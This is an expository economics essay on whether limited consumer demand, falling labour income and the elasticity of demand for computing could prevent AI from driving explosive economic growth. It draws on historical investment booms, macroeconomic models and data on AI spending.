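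Comparing the BIS model with one that finds the best possible investment path shows how much depends on the market. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate, and calculates the best share of output to invest in AI. If AI only automates tasks, the best share generally rises over time, because the benefits of automation arrive gradually. If AI only speeds up research, the best share falls, because new ideas become harder to find. With both effects, it falls at first and rises later. The calculation doesn't require inventors to find paying customers. In Saint-Paul's model, too, invention could stop in a market when a planner would have continued it.

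BIS also lists earlier investment booms: canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s, and the internet in the late 1990s. Each started with a real breakthrough that attracted more capital than sales could justify, and each ended with a fall in investment and a recession. But the canals and railways remained. Caballero opens his paper with Keynes's 1931 remark that the building of 1925 to 1929 had enormously enriched the world, although some of it was ill-judged. These booms show that investors can get ahead of final demand for several years before they notice and cut back.

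### Soviet industrialisation

The Soviet Union and China are the best-known large economies in which investment led growth for decades. The table gives rough figures, and the Soviet ones are Western estimates because official statistics exaggerated growth. The last column divides the typical investment share by the growth rate to show how much investment the economy needed for each percentage point of growth.

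| Economy and period | Investment share of output | Growth a year | Investment per point of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1928–37 | rose from about 10% to 25% | 5–6% | about 3 |
| Soviet Union, 1950s | 15–20% | 5–6% | about 3 |
| Soviet Union, early 1980s | about 30% | about 2% | about 15 |
| China, 2001–10 | rose from about 34% to 47% | 10.5% | about 4 |
| China, 2012–19 | fell from about 46% to 43% | 7% | about 6 |
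| China, 2024 | about 41% | 5% | about 8 |

The Soviet Union of the 1930s came closest to growing while consumption stood still. Between 1928, when Stalin's first five-year plan began, and 1937, household consumption fell from about 80% of output to a little over half. Output rose by roughly 60%, so total consumption rose by only about 7%, hardly more than the population. Planners made this choice rather than savers, and they enforced it by seizing grain from peasants, millions of whom starved in 1932 and 1933. The episode shows that output can grow for nearly a decade while consumption per person barely rises, but not that people would freely choose this.

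The measured growth rate for this period also depends heavily on which year's prices are used. At the prices of 1928, when machines were scarce and expensive, Soviet output grew about twice as fast as it did at 1937 prices.

After the war, Soviet growth slowed while investment's share of output roughly doubled. In *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), William Easterly and Stanley Fischer blamed sharply diminishing returns to capital. The Soviet economy was bad at replacing workers with machines, so new machines needed workers who were no longer available. If output had been proportional to capital, the higher investment share would have sped up growth.

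The Soviet boom ended because of a shortage of workers, which a fully automated economy would not face. Consumers still wanted more goods, and they queued for meat and waited years for cars. The Soviet experience is therefore weak evidence against AI-driven growth, and it does not show whether satiation would limit it.

### China since 2000

China's growth was faster and its households did much better. Household consumption fell as a share of GDP, from about 47% in 2000 to about 34% in 2010, but GDP rose 2.7-fold, so consumption still roughly doubled, growing about 7% a year. Even with nearly half of output going into investment, the economy never grew more than about 14% in a year, less than half the explosive rate.

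Several things slowed China down. The financial crisis of 2008 cut foreign demand for its goods. The government replaced it with a huge building programme, much of it housing and transport, and investment's share of GDP peaked at about 47% in 2011. Around the same time the working-age population began to shrink, and new roads, factories and flats added less output than earlier ones had. In 2020 the government limited borrowing by property developers. The largest of them, Evergrande, defaulted the following year, and housing construction collapsed.

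Some of this fits Luxemburg's argument. China's net exports were nearly 9% of GDP in 2007, so part of its new capacity served foreign buyers. BIS reports that exports again supported growth in 2025, when domestic demand was weak and investment was moving from property to advanced manufacturing. The world as a whole has nobody to export to. Housing investment also depends on final buyers, because a block of flats is worth building only if people will eventually live in it. When developers had built more than families wanted or could afford, the investment stopped.

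Unlike a block of flats, a robot factory makes goods that can be used in more factories. China has plenty of such factories, but they ultimately supplied consumers, builders and foreign customers, and growth slowed when their demand did. China is therefore not an example of an economy in which most machines were used to make more machines.

Chinese households are not satiated either. They consume about 40% of GDP, compared with nearly 70% in the United States, partly because they save a lot and partly because they receive a smaller share of national income.

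## What if automation takes away the buyers' income?

Chinese households consume little partly because they receive a small share of national income. Automation could have a similar effect in any country by moving income from workers to the people who own the machines. The writer Martin Ford, whom Imas quotes, argued in *The Lights in the Tunnel* that full automation would send an economy built on mass production into decline, because wage earners are also the people who buy the products.

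Workers who lose their wages to automation still want things but can't pay for them, so this worry is different from satiation. But if the income goes to owners who already have nearly everything they want, demand stops growing much sooner, because only the owners have to be satiated. Suppose nobody wants to consume more than $1 million a year. At 30% growth, average world output per person would take about 14 years to reach that level from Gaggl's $23,000. If a tenth of the people received all the income, they would all have enough once the average reached $100,000, which would take less than six years.

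### Fish and coconuts

Imas explains the problem with a story about an island where a hundred workers catch fish and pick coconuts, using nets and ladders that belong to ten owners. The workers spend all their wages. Each owner eats ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more.

When someone invents nets that work by themselves, the workers move to the coconut groves. Fish becomes cheaper and output rises. Then someone invents a machine that picks coconuts, and the workers have no other jobs to move to, so they earn nothing and buy nothing. The owners still want 200 items a day between them, although their machines could produce 10,000. If the 100 workers used to eat four items each a day, output would fall from 600 to 200.

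The workers could go back to fishing by hand for one another, unless the owners control the water and the groves. In *Alex Imas*, an Empiricrafting podcast interview, the economist Seth Benzell similarly says that people who lose their jobs could in principle employ themselves. A reader objected under Imas's essay that somebody has to build the coconut pickers and would earn wages for it, but this objection fails if other machines build them.

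### How output falls from 100 to 52

Imas's formal model doesn't need owners to stop buying altogether. They only have to spend less of each extra dollar than workers do. Economists call this fraction the marginal propensity to consume, and Imas sets it at 90% for workers and 20% for owners. Households also spend a baseline amount of 38 that doesn't depend on their income. Workers start with 60% of income, so households spend this much of each extra dollar that the economy earns:

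0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

In the simplest version, firms don't invest and produce only what households buy. Output therefore equals 38 plus 0.62 times output, so output is 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100.

AI then cuts labour's share of income to 5% and lowers prices by 30%. Cheaper goods raise baseline spending only to 40, because people are close to satiation. Households now spend 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235 of each extra dollar. If firms kept producing 100, households would buy only 40 + 23.5 = 63.5. Firms would cut output to match, which would lower incomes and reduce purchases to 54.9, then 52.9, and so on. Output settles at 40 / (1 − 0.235), or about 52.

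Output falls this far because nobody borrows or invests the owners' savings, so each dollar an owner saves is a dollar of sales that some firm loses. The model also does not specify who does the baseline spending. Workers earn only about 2.6 of the 52, so they must borrow or use up their savings unless owners do most of that spending.

The result depends heavily on how much baseline spending rises when prices fall. The table varies that response, leaves Imas's other numbers unchanged, and shows how far labour's share could drop before output fell.

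| Rise in baseline spending | Output falls if labour's share drops below |
|---|---|
| 5% (Imas's example) | 57% |
| 25% | 46% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 6% |

If baseline spending rose by more than about 110%, output would not fall even if workers received nothing.

### Savings, investment and interest rates

When people save more, interest rates normally fall and firms borrow the savings to build things, so the money still gets spent. But interest rates can't fall far below zero, because people would rather hold cash than pay to lend.

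Imas's second version includes investment and this floor. Before AI, output is 100 and investment is 15% of it. After labour's share collapses, investment would have to exceed 50% of output to keep output at 100. If no possible interest rate persuades firms to invest that much, sales fall and firms need fewer machines. Output drops to about 37, and the capital stock shrinks by a similar proportion. Investment makes the slump worse because Imas ties it to expected sales, but owners who wanted machines for wealth or power might keep building them even if sales fell.

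A small fall in labour's share of income can cause a slump. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, study an economy where workers spend all they earn and owners also value wealth for its own sake. AI raises the owners' share of income from 40% to 43%, and the economy could eventually produce 10% more. Output starts at 100, of which owners spend and invest 40. If the central bank holds the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) constant, that 40 doesn't change. Because workers spend all their income, output settles where the owners' 43% share equals 40, which is at about 93. Output falls by 7%, and workers' income falls by nearly 12%.

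If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, output gradually rises by the full 10%. Investment increases first, and workers' consumption falls for a while before rising above its starting level. The central bank faces two difficulties. Real wages have to fall at first, and because employers rarely cut money wages, this happens through higher prices. Later, workers' weak spending lowers the interest rate needed for full employment, possibly below zero. Fornaro and Wolf suggest employment subsidies, which reduce firms' costs and support workers' incomes.

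They don't predict a slump, and they note that if AI sped up technical progress, the prospect of fast growth could raise investment and owners' consumption. That effect would be much stronger in explosive growth than in their example, where output rises once by 10% and then stops growing.

### Why Imas doubts that output will fall

Imas thinks AI will probably not shrink the economy, and gives four reasons:

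- Automation will be gradual, because people will keep work that needs physical presence, trust or a human decision that the law requires.
- Owners may never be fully satiated. They might pay for AI companions, virtual reality or longer lives.
- People with money to invest can create new products and markets, so firms need not assume that nobody will buy.
- Governments would probably respond with social insurance, shorter working weeks or public funds before GDP started to shrink.

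The argument about gradual automation is weaker than it looks, because in Imas's example output starts to fall once labour's share drops from 60% to just under 57%. A slow decline helps mainly by giving owners time to find new things to buy and governments time to act. Imas acknowledges in the interview that economists disagree about how much less of each extra dollar the rich spend.

Even so, he expects weak demand to keep growth toward the lower end of current forecasts. Weak demand could prevent explosive growth much more easily than growth in general, because explosive growth would require demand to rise by 30% a year.

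### Robots Are Us

Falling wages could also shrink the economy by reducing saving. Benzell and co-authors show how in *Robots Are Us*, which Imas summarises. People in their model work and save when young and spend their savings when old. They buy "corn", which stands for goods that machines and software can make, and "prayers", which stand for personal services such as therapy. Some workers can write code, and the rest can only supply prayers.

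If code starts to stay useful for longer, firms hire more coders at first. Wages rise, young people save more, and the capital stock grows. But old code accumulates and competes with new code. Imas's example is Junior, a chess program that nobody needs to pay a programmer to improve once it easily beats every human. Coders' wages fall, and as coders move into providing prayers, wages fall there too. Young people then save less, so the next generation has fewer machines.

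In one simulation with a low saving rate of 20%, national income rises by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below its starting point. The capital stock shrinks by 65% and wages fall by 25%. The generation alive when code improves is better off, but later generations are worse off. With a saving rate of 85%, people end up permanently better off.

The same mechanism can operate in a fully automated economy, where the growth rate is sA − δ, the saving rate times output per unit of capital, minus the depreciation rate. If each unit of capital produces 0.4 units of output a year and 5% of capital wears out annually, a drop in saving from 25% to 12.5% of output would cut growth from 5% to zero.

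Interest rates soar in *Robots Are Us* because Benzell's owners spend too much, whereas Imas's owners spend too little and rates get stuck at the floor. In the Empiricrafting interview, Benzell said he would bet on high rates, because people who expect to become richer have less reason to save. He also admitted that his result is unstable, because if a single patient group kept saving, such as the Catholic Church or the owners of Harvard's endowment, high interest rates would eventually make it rich enough to rebuild the capital stock. The saving habits of the very rich suggest that such groups already exist. The decline in Benzell's model also takes generations, since each period lasts 30 to 40 years.

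### Output that reaches no consumers

In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published a scenario in which AI produces "ghost GDP", output that is counted in GDP but never reaches consumers. Firms replace office workers with AI, the laid-off workers spend less, and other firms respond to falling sales by cutting costs with more AI.

The trading firm Citadel Securities replied in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* that a lasting slump would require much faster adoption of AI, near-total replacement of labour, no response from governments, almost no extra investment, and computing that could expand without limit (passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI*, 2026). Much faster adoption is plausible, but near-total replacement isn't necessary, because in Fornaro and Wolf's example moving three percentage points of income is enough if the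 central bank doesn't respond.

Citadel also pointed out that, by the definition of GDP, some kind of spending must rise if output does. This is a good answer to the idea of ghost GDP, but it doesn't rule out a slump, because in a slump output doesn't rise.

Workers may also lose less income than their falling share suggests. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) notes that labour income is GDP multiplied by labour's share, so a smaller share of a larger economy can be worth more. In its example, output per person would grow by 2% a year without AI, with 60% going to labour. The table extends the example to show how fast output would have to grow for total labour income after ten years to match what it would have been without AI.

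| Labour's share after ten years | Growth a year needed |
|---|---|
| 45% | 5% |
| 30% | 9% |
| 15% | 17% |
| 5% | 31% |

Ten years of explosive growth would roughly make up for a fall in labour's share to 5%. In Imas's scenario, workers become poor because their share collapses and output falls too. But if workers lose income before output catches up, their lost spending could stop the growth that would have protected them.

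Some workers can also lose much more than others even when total labour income barely changes. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, describe an extreme case in which American GDP grows by 15% a year by 2030. GDP is then 32% higher than it would be without AI, but labour's share of it has fallen from 60% to 45%, so total labour income is about 1% lower. Compared with the path without AI, wages are 11.5% lower for office and professional workers, nearly a fifth of whom are unemployed, and 34% higher in other jobs.

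Korinek and colleagues leave out the possibility that lost jobs reduce demand, which in turn eliminates more jobs. In Imas's version without investment, households would have to raise baseline spending by 68% to buy the output in this extreme case. Higher investment could fill much of the gap, as it did in the Soviet Union and China.

### Five conditions and a bet

In September 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and Imas listed the lack of buyers among several obstacles to rapid growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are already exploding and that standard growth theory allows the economy to double every year. They argue that growth above 10% would require five things at once:

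- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, rather than on human services or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, which would already double output in about 15 years. If each of the five conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time. The conditions are probably not independent, though. Rapid automated research, for example, would also produce new goods and reasons to invest.

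Moll, but not Imas, has bet on this view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the side betting on fast growth wins if American real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its highest level a year or more earlier. Moll staked $40,000 against fast growth, and the philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on it. On the same terms, Andrew Ho staked $200,000 against fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 on it. At these odds, a bet on fast growth breaks even on average if the chance of winning is 20%.

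The bet can't show whether demand is the obstacle, because Moll would also win if automation were slow. It measures growth by chain-weighted GDP, so even a huge increase in cheap machine-made goods might not count as 15% growth.

### Giving people money to spend

Governments could restore buying power by moving income back to people who would spend it. In Imas's simplest version, about 57% of income would have to go to people who spend like workers for output to return to 100. Wages would provide 5%, so transfers would have to provide the other 52%. To double output to 200, 86% of income would have to reach them. These shares would be smaller if owners invested or if people bought more as prices fell.

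Imas prefers a public wealth fund, which would own shares in companies and pay dividends to every citizen, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does. People couldn't sell their stakes, so nobody could lose them through bad luck, poor choices or fraud. He argues that a fund would discourage investment less than taxing AI companies would, but that depends on how the fund gets its shares. Alaska used oil revenue, but a fund for AI profits might have to buy shares with taxes or borrowed money, or require companies to hand them over. Investors who expected this might invest less.

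The timing of payments matters too. Benzell said in the interview that a fund which paid only retirement income would encourage people to spend less of their income now. Such a fund might not prevent Imas's slump, but it might help in *Robots Are Us*, where the economy needs more saving. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes quicker help for people who lose their jobs. According to the podcast Justified Posteriors, her "AI Adjustment Insurance" would combine longer unemployment benefits with retraining.

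### What would help soon, and what would help later

In the first few years, interest rates and transfers would matter most, because wages and many prices change too slowly to prevent a slump by themselves. Central banks can cut rates quickly, and governments can send people money even when rates can't go any lower.

Owners also still seem willing to spend and invest. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, judged that spending on AI was strong, and that rising share prices had so far supported spending in the United States even more than AI investment had. That suggests shareholders buy more as they get richer. But he called spending driven by AI fragile, and a fall in share prices could reduce both shareholders' purchases and AI investment at the same time.

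Over decades, prices have time to adjust. An owner whose machines catch more fish than he wants to eat loses little by selling the rest cheaply, so a worker with a small income could buy a lot. Workers could earn that income by offering anything owners still want, such as music or companionship. Prices wouldn't reach zero, because machines would still need energy, land and materials.

Cheap goods wouldn't help people who had no income. If they owned nothing and could do nothing that owners wanted, the economy would produce only what owners wanted to consume, invest or give away. Lower interest rates wouldn't solve this, because satiated owners wouldn't consume more at any interest rate. Lasting transfers or a broadly owned wealth fund would still work, because they would give income to people who wanted to buy more. If no one wanted to consume more than $1 million a year, sharing income equally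 would let demand keep up with 30% growth for about 14 years, rather than less than six.

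## Can demand for computing absorb the extra output?

No matter how widely income was shared, each person could eat, wear and watch only so much. Demand for computing might escape that limit, because computers can work for people while they do other things. Whether that demand could support explosive growth depends on how much more computing people buy as it gets cheaper, and on what they use it for.

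### Kelly's case for insatiable demand

Technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *No Limit for Better*, an essay on his blog The Technium, that intelligence may be the only resource people make for which demand is insatiable. Netflix, by contrast, can offer unlimited viewing for a fixed fee because its customers run out of hours or interest. Kelly's friends run a medical service that gives billionaires unlimited care for a retainer, and most clients rarely use much of it.

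He expects demand for AI to grow in three waves. In the first, companies count the people who use AI, and that number stops growing once everyone does. In the second, they count hours of use, which can't exceed 24 a day per person. In the third, they count tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write and that providers charge for. AI agents can pass work to other agents, so one person could set thousands of them to work overnight and then pay for another day to improve the result.

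However, spending on a piece of work may not rise even if the work can always be improved. Suppose a document contains errors that would cost its owner $1,000, and each check by an agent removes nine-tenths of the errors that remain. The first check is worth $900, the second $90, the third $9 and the fourth 90 cents. At $5 a check, the owner buys three and spends $15. If the price falls to 50 cents, the owner buys four and spends $2. Kelly expects total spending on AI to rise as tokens get cheaper, but that would require people to keep finding new jobs for agents.

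### Quiggin's knife-edge

As with cotton and steel, a price cut raises total spending on computing only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1. If the price halves, for example, people must more than double their use to spend more.

Small differences in elasticity matter a lot when prices fall a long way. The table shows what happens when the price falls by a factor of 1,000, ignoring any effect of rising incomes.

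| Price elasticity | Computing bought, as a multiple | Spending, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2,000 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 32,000 | 32 |

The economist John Quiggin used this idea in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), a blog post about the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of runaway technological change. Computers were then doubling in power about every two years, or improving a thousandfold in twenty. If the elasticity is below 1, computing becomes almost free but makes up a shrinking share of the economy, and growth elsewhere continues as usual. If it is above 1, computing takes a rising share, and the whole economy's growth rate moves toward computing's rate of progress. His example was communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% around 1990, at least for anything people could send digitally.

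Only an elasticity very close to 1 would keep the economy growing at about 3% a year, so he called the situation a knife-edge. He thought the elasticity was a bit above 1. A reader replied that it must be higher than that, since computing had spread from a few government machines in the 1940s to cars and phones.

There may be a reason for an elasticity near 1. Quiggin pointed to problems like weather forecasting, where steady improvements require exponentially more computation. If every doubling of computing brings the same benefit, the total benefit of x units is a × ln(x), where a is a constant, and one more unit is worth a/x. People buy computing until that equals the price p, so

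p × x = a

They spend the same amount whatever the price.

In November 2026, Quiggin reposted a longer version of the argument with a new introduction (Quiggin 2026). He writes there that the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant. He thinks super-intelligent agents could make AI grow until it takes over the economy, or AI might transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others mostly unchanged. In the second case, investors would lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He finds this second outcome "a bit more plausible" at the moment, and links to a chart of token spending levelling off.

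### Prices and spending since 2023

The price of AI has fallen much faster than the price of computer chips did. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to AI models. The price of a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years. But the average price customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025, because they moved to better models.

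Demirer and colleagues estimated elasticity by comparing sellers that offer the same open-source model. A seller that cut its price by 1% sold about 1.1% more tokens, with a margin of error from roughly 0.7% to 1.5%. Some of those sales were taken from other sellers, so a general price cut must raise total use by less. They therefore doubt that falling prices raise total spending in the short run. They don't rule this out in the long run, because firms need time to decide how to use AI.

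*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same marketplace, also found that demand was inelastic overall. But some very cheap models spread into so many products that total use rose sharply.

Total spending has grown much faster than the short-run estimates suggest. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar, interviewed in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, estimates that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. June's spending was equivalent to $175 billion a year. If spending grew smoothly, these figures imply that it roughly tripled over the year, and Azhar found that growth had not slowed since December 2025. Azhar's team built the estimate from about a thousand companies and removed money that one AI company passed on to another. The estimate is unaudited, although Azhar's earlier forecast for June turned out too low.

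Suppose prices fell about 32-fold in a year, as the price of GPT-4's abilities did, while spending tripled. Use would then have risen about 95-fold, an elasticity of ln 95 / ln 32, or about 1.3. That probably overstates the response to price, because AI also became able to do new things and many firms were only starting to use it. Firms still have room to use more. The median American business on the payments platform Ramp, whose customers lean toward technology, spends only $11 per employee a month on AI.

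The evidence of a slowdown is less clear than it looks. Fortune (2026) reported in June that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, according to an index from the data firm Silicon Data. Citadel Securities' *Global Macro Strategy Tokenomics* discusses a decline in Silicon Data's index, which may partly reflect customers switching to cheaper models. But the index tracks the price and mix of tokens purchased, so it can move in the opposite direction from total spending.

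### AI investment and American growth

Companies are investing much more in AI than customers are yet spending on it. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| Year | Capital spending by the five firms | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
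| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The shares are approximate because the firms also invest outside the United States and spend some of the money on warehouses and offices. Even so, the 2026 forecast is well above the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, which peaked at about 1.5% of GDP. AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in American GDP in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, or roughly 0.4 percentage points.

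Official statistics show a similar surge, although they cover all computing. According to FRED's *Contributions to percent change in real private fixed investment* (2025), computing equipment and software added 7.6 percentage points to the annual growth rate of private fixed investment in the first quarter of 2025 and 4.5 points in the second. Private fixed investment is about 18% of GDP, so they added about 1.3 and 0.8 points to GDP growth, before subtracting imports.

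Investment in such equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026 (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). The government has since raised its estimate of GDP growth for that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3% (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Even the higher figure is only a seventh of the explosive rate.

Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) points out that firms imported much of the equipment, so its net contribution to American growth was modest. But the imports count toward the output of the countries that made them, and explosive growth concerns the whole world. Prices also show that demand for hardware was running ahead of supply. Computer prices, which had been falling, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, according to *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker,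 2026).

If the five firms' spending kept doubling every year while the rest of the economy grew by 2%, GDP growth would first exceed 30% in 2032, assuming constant prices and that all the equipment is made domestically. Their spending would then make up 58% of GDP. Investors would accept this only if they expected an enormous market for what the machines produce.

### What investors seem to expect

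Wachter and Wachter use the investment figures to work out how much more productive AI would have to become for the firms to break even. They start the five firms with $620 billion of capital, a quarter of which wears out each year. If productivity in AI rises m-fold, the firms want m times as much capital. Building it in the first year and replacing what wears out over the next three would cost, in billions of dollars:

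620 × (1.75m − 0.75)

Capital spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, so m is about 2.7. If productivity rises by less than that, the firms will lose money.

This is an estimate of what managers believe, and Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the managers could be wrong. The boom could be a bubble, or each firm could be expecting to win a large share of the same market. They assume that capital in AI has to earn 15% a year. The extra $1.05 trillion of capital that the firms want would then have to bring in about $420 billion a year after paying for staff and electricity, to cover that return and replace the 25% of the capital that wears out each year. That is more than twice the annual rate at which customers were spending on generative AI in June 2026, but if spending kept growing at the same pace, it would pass $420 billion within a year. Some of the equipment also serves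 the firms' own products, such as search and advertising, which Azhar's figure would mostly leave out.

Wachter and Wachter then allow for two further jumps in productivity of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50% chance. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty.

| Further jumps | Probability | AI's share of output | Addition to GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
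| None | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% |

Even with two more jumps, AI adds only about 8% a year to GDP on average from 2024 to 2030. Other investors may expect less. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports that a workshop of economists concluded that financial markets are not pricing in imminent transformative AI.

The investment figures are also weak evidence against the demand objection, because the model adds AI's output to other output at a fixed price. Its customers never tire of AI services, however much they buy. If the price fell as these services became plentiful, the firms would need a larger rise in physical output to earn the same money.

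### Firms buy computing to make other things

Firms buy most computing to produce something else. On the marketplace OpenRouter, programming accounts for nearly half of all tokens, and role-play, in which people chat with AI characters for fun, for about 15%. These figures overstate programming's share of AI use overall, because most OpenRouter customers are software developers. GDP counts the tokens firms use up only through the value of the final product, so the tokens' value depends on what customers will pay for that product.

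Suppose computing makes up 5% of the cost of an accounting service. If its price halves, the service becomes 2.5% cheaper and customers might buy 1% more. The firm would use hardly any more computing unless it also replaced some of its staff. Economists combine the two effects in a standard formula:

elasticity of demand for computing = sE + (1 − s)σ

Here, s is computing's share of the firm's costs, E is the price elasticity of demand for the final product, and σ measures how easily the firm can replace other inputs with computing. The table uses E = 0.5 and σ = 2.

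| Computing's share of costs | Elasticity of demand for computing |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1.25 |
| 95% | 0.6 |

At first, demand for computing is elastic because each price cut lets it replace more workers. Once it does nearly all the work, customers have to buy more of the final product before firms need much more computing. In this example, spending on computing grows with each price cut until computing makes up two-thirds of costs, and then shrinks. Rapid growth in AI spending today is therefore compatible with satiation later. The elasticity of demand for cotton similarly fell from 2.1 to almost zero.

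Kelly's armies of agents face the same limit, because agents that hire other agents are all working on a task for somebody. The hiring could continue without human customers only if owners wanted more machines as an end in itself, or if AI systems had wants of their own.

People could also consume more computing directly, in games, virtual worlds or conversations with AI companions. These take up the user's time, so to absorb the extra output, computing would have to make each hour much more valuable.

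### Garicano's shortage of problems

Luis Garicano's *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025) models what happens when there is more computing than useful work for it. Each solved problem is worth 1, and each unit of computing can attempt one problem without human help. Suppose there are 100 problems and the AI solves 80% of those it attempts. With 90 units of computing, every unit is in use and earns 0.8, so computing earns 72 in total. With 110 units, ten have no problem to attempt. Their owners compete for work until the price of computing falls to zero, and all the income goes to whoever controls the problems.

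Garicano himself replies that people can create more problems for AI to solve. An entrepreneur has to turn a messy need into a task that AI can attempt, by specifying the job, supplying the data, checking the result and making it safe to pay for. If this costs 0.3 per task and AI creates 0.8 of value, entrepreneurs keep adding tasks until computing is scarce again and earns 0.5 per task. If it costs 0.8 or more, they stop adding tasks, and the price of computing stays at zero. Garicano thinks a vast stock of hard problems remains, for example in personalised education, continuous medical care, infrastructure and scientific discovery.

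The model leaves out satiation by assuming that the millionth problem is worth as much as the first. If problems vary in value and entrepreneurs take on the most valuable first, they will eventually stop even when computing is free. With a setup cost of 0.3 and a success rate of 80%, nobody would set up a task worth less than 0.375 (0.3 / 0.8). If AI took over most of the preparation and cut that cost to 0.1, tasks worth as little as 0.125 would become worthwhile. Cheaper AI can therefore create more work for AI, but each new task is worth less than the ones before it.

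Research could break this pattern, because a discovery can raise new questions that are worth more than the old ones. A treatment that lets people live longer, for example, makes research into the diseases of old age more valuable. But most research eventually needs a buyer. In Saint-Paul's model, firms may stop inventing when people are close to satiated, even if the inventions would make people better off. Research could absorb a great deal of computing only if it kept leading to things that people wanted, or if governments and others paid for knowledge that nobody else would buy.

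## Could health, rivalry, philanthropy or space absorb the output?

A few human wants may have no ceiling, and health is the one that most people already spend heavily on.

### Health and longer life

In a discussion with Vollrath, Davidson described robots that mine materials and build factories to make more robots. People might stop once they have enough robots for their immediate needs, or they might make a huge number because robots can do medical research and people will pay a great deal to stay healthy.

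Vollrath made a large concession when he accepted that health, unlike refrigerators, might have no satiation point. "I always want more health, but I won't always want more butlers," he wrote. He thought people might want health even more as their lives became more comfortable, since a good life is more worth prolonging. If robots improved health, he could see people letting them multiply without limit.

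The economists Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, explained in 2007 why richer people might spend a growing share of their income on health. A third car adds little to a year of life, but an extra year adds a whole year of enjoyment. People in their basic model choose health care and other consumption to get the highest value of life expectancy multiplied by wellbeing per year. The best split is

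health spending / other consumption = E₁ / E₂

where E₁ is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending rises by 1%, and E₂ is the percentage by which yearly wellbeing rises when other consumption rises by 1%. As people get richer E₂ falls, so health's share grows unless E₁ falls as fast.

Hall and Jones set η, the rate at which marginal utility falls, at 2. Suppose yearly wellbeing is then 5 − 1/c, where c is other consumption, and E₁ stays at 0.05. Life expectancy starts at 77 years.

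| Other consumption | Value of one more year of life | Health spending | Health's share of spending | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 17% | 77 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.9 | 31% | 83 |
| 10 | 490 | 24.5 | 71% | 98 |

Total spending rises 29-fold from the first row to the last, which would take 13 years at 30% growth, and health takes most of the increase. Satiation in other goods therefore strengthens this source of demand, because people will pay more for extra time alive if they tire of cars and clothes faster.

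The result reverses if health care stops lengthening life. Hall and Jones note that if nobody could live past 100, health spending would stop rising once people reached that age. When they set η close to 1, health's share falls because each extra dollar of care adds less and less life. In their full simulations, the best health share for the United States in 2050 is between 23% and 45%. Life expectancy reaches only about 81.5 years, and large differences in spending change it little.

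The record partly supports Hall and Jones. Health's share of American spending, excluding investment, rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. According to NBER Reporter's *Research Summary* (2013), the share was rising in every rich country with data. *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise*, from the American budget watchdog CRFB, reports official projections that health spending will rise from 18.4% of GDP in 2025 to 20.6% in 2034. At that pace, it would reach about 24% in 2050, in the lower part of Hall and Jones's range.

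But the rise in health's share may not be due to income. Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2013), in *Income and Health Spending*, used oil price shocks to isolate the effect of income. They estimated that health spending rises by 0.7% when income rises by 1%, with a margin of error reaching up to 1.1%. They also doubted that higher incomes raise health spending much by encouraging medical invention. Hall and Jones knew that studies of individual Americans found health spending rising by less than 1% for each 1% rise in income, but suspected that insurance hid the effect of income by limiting people's choices.

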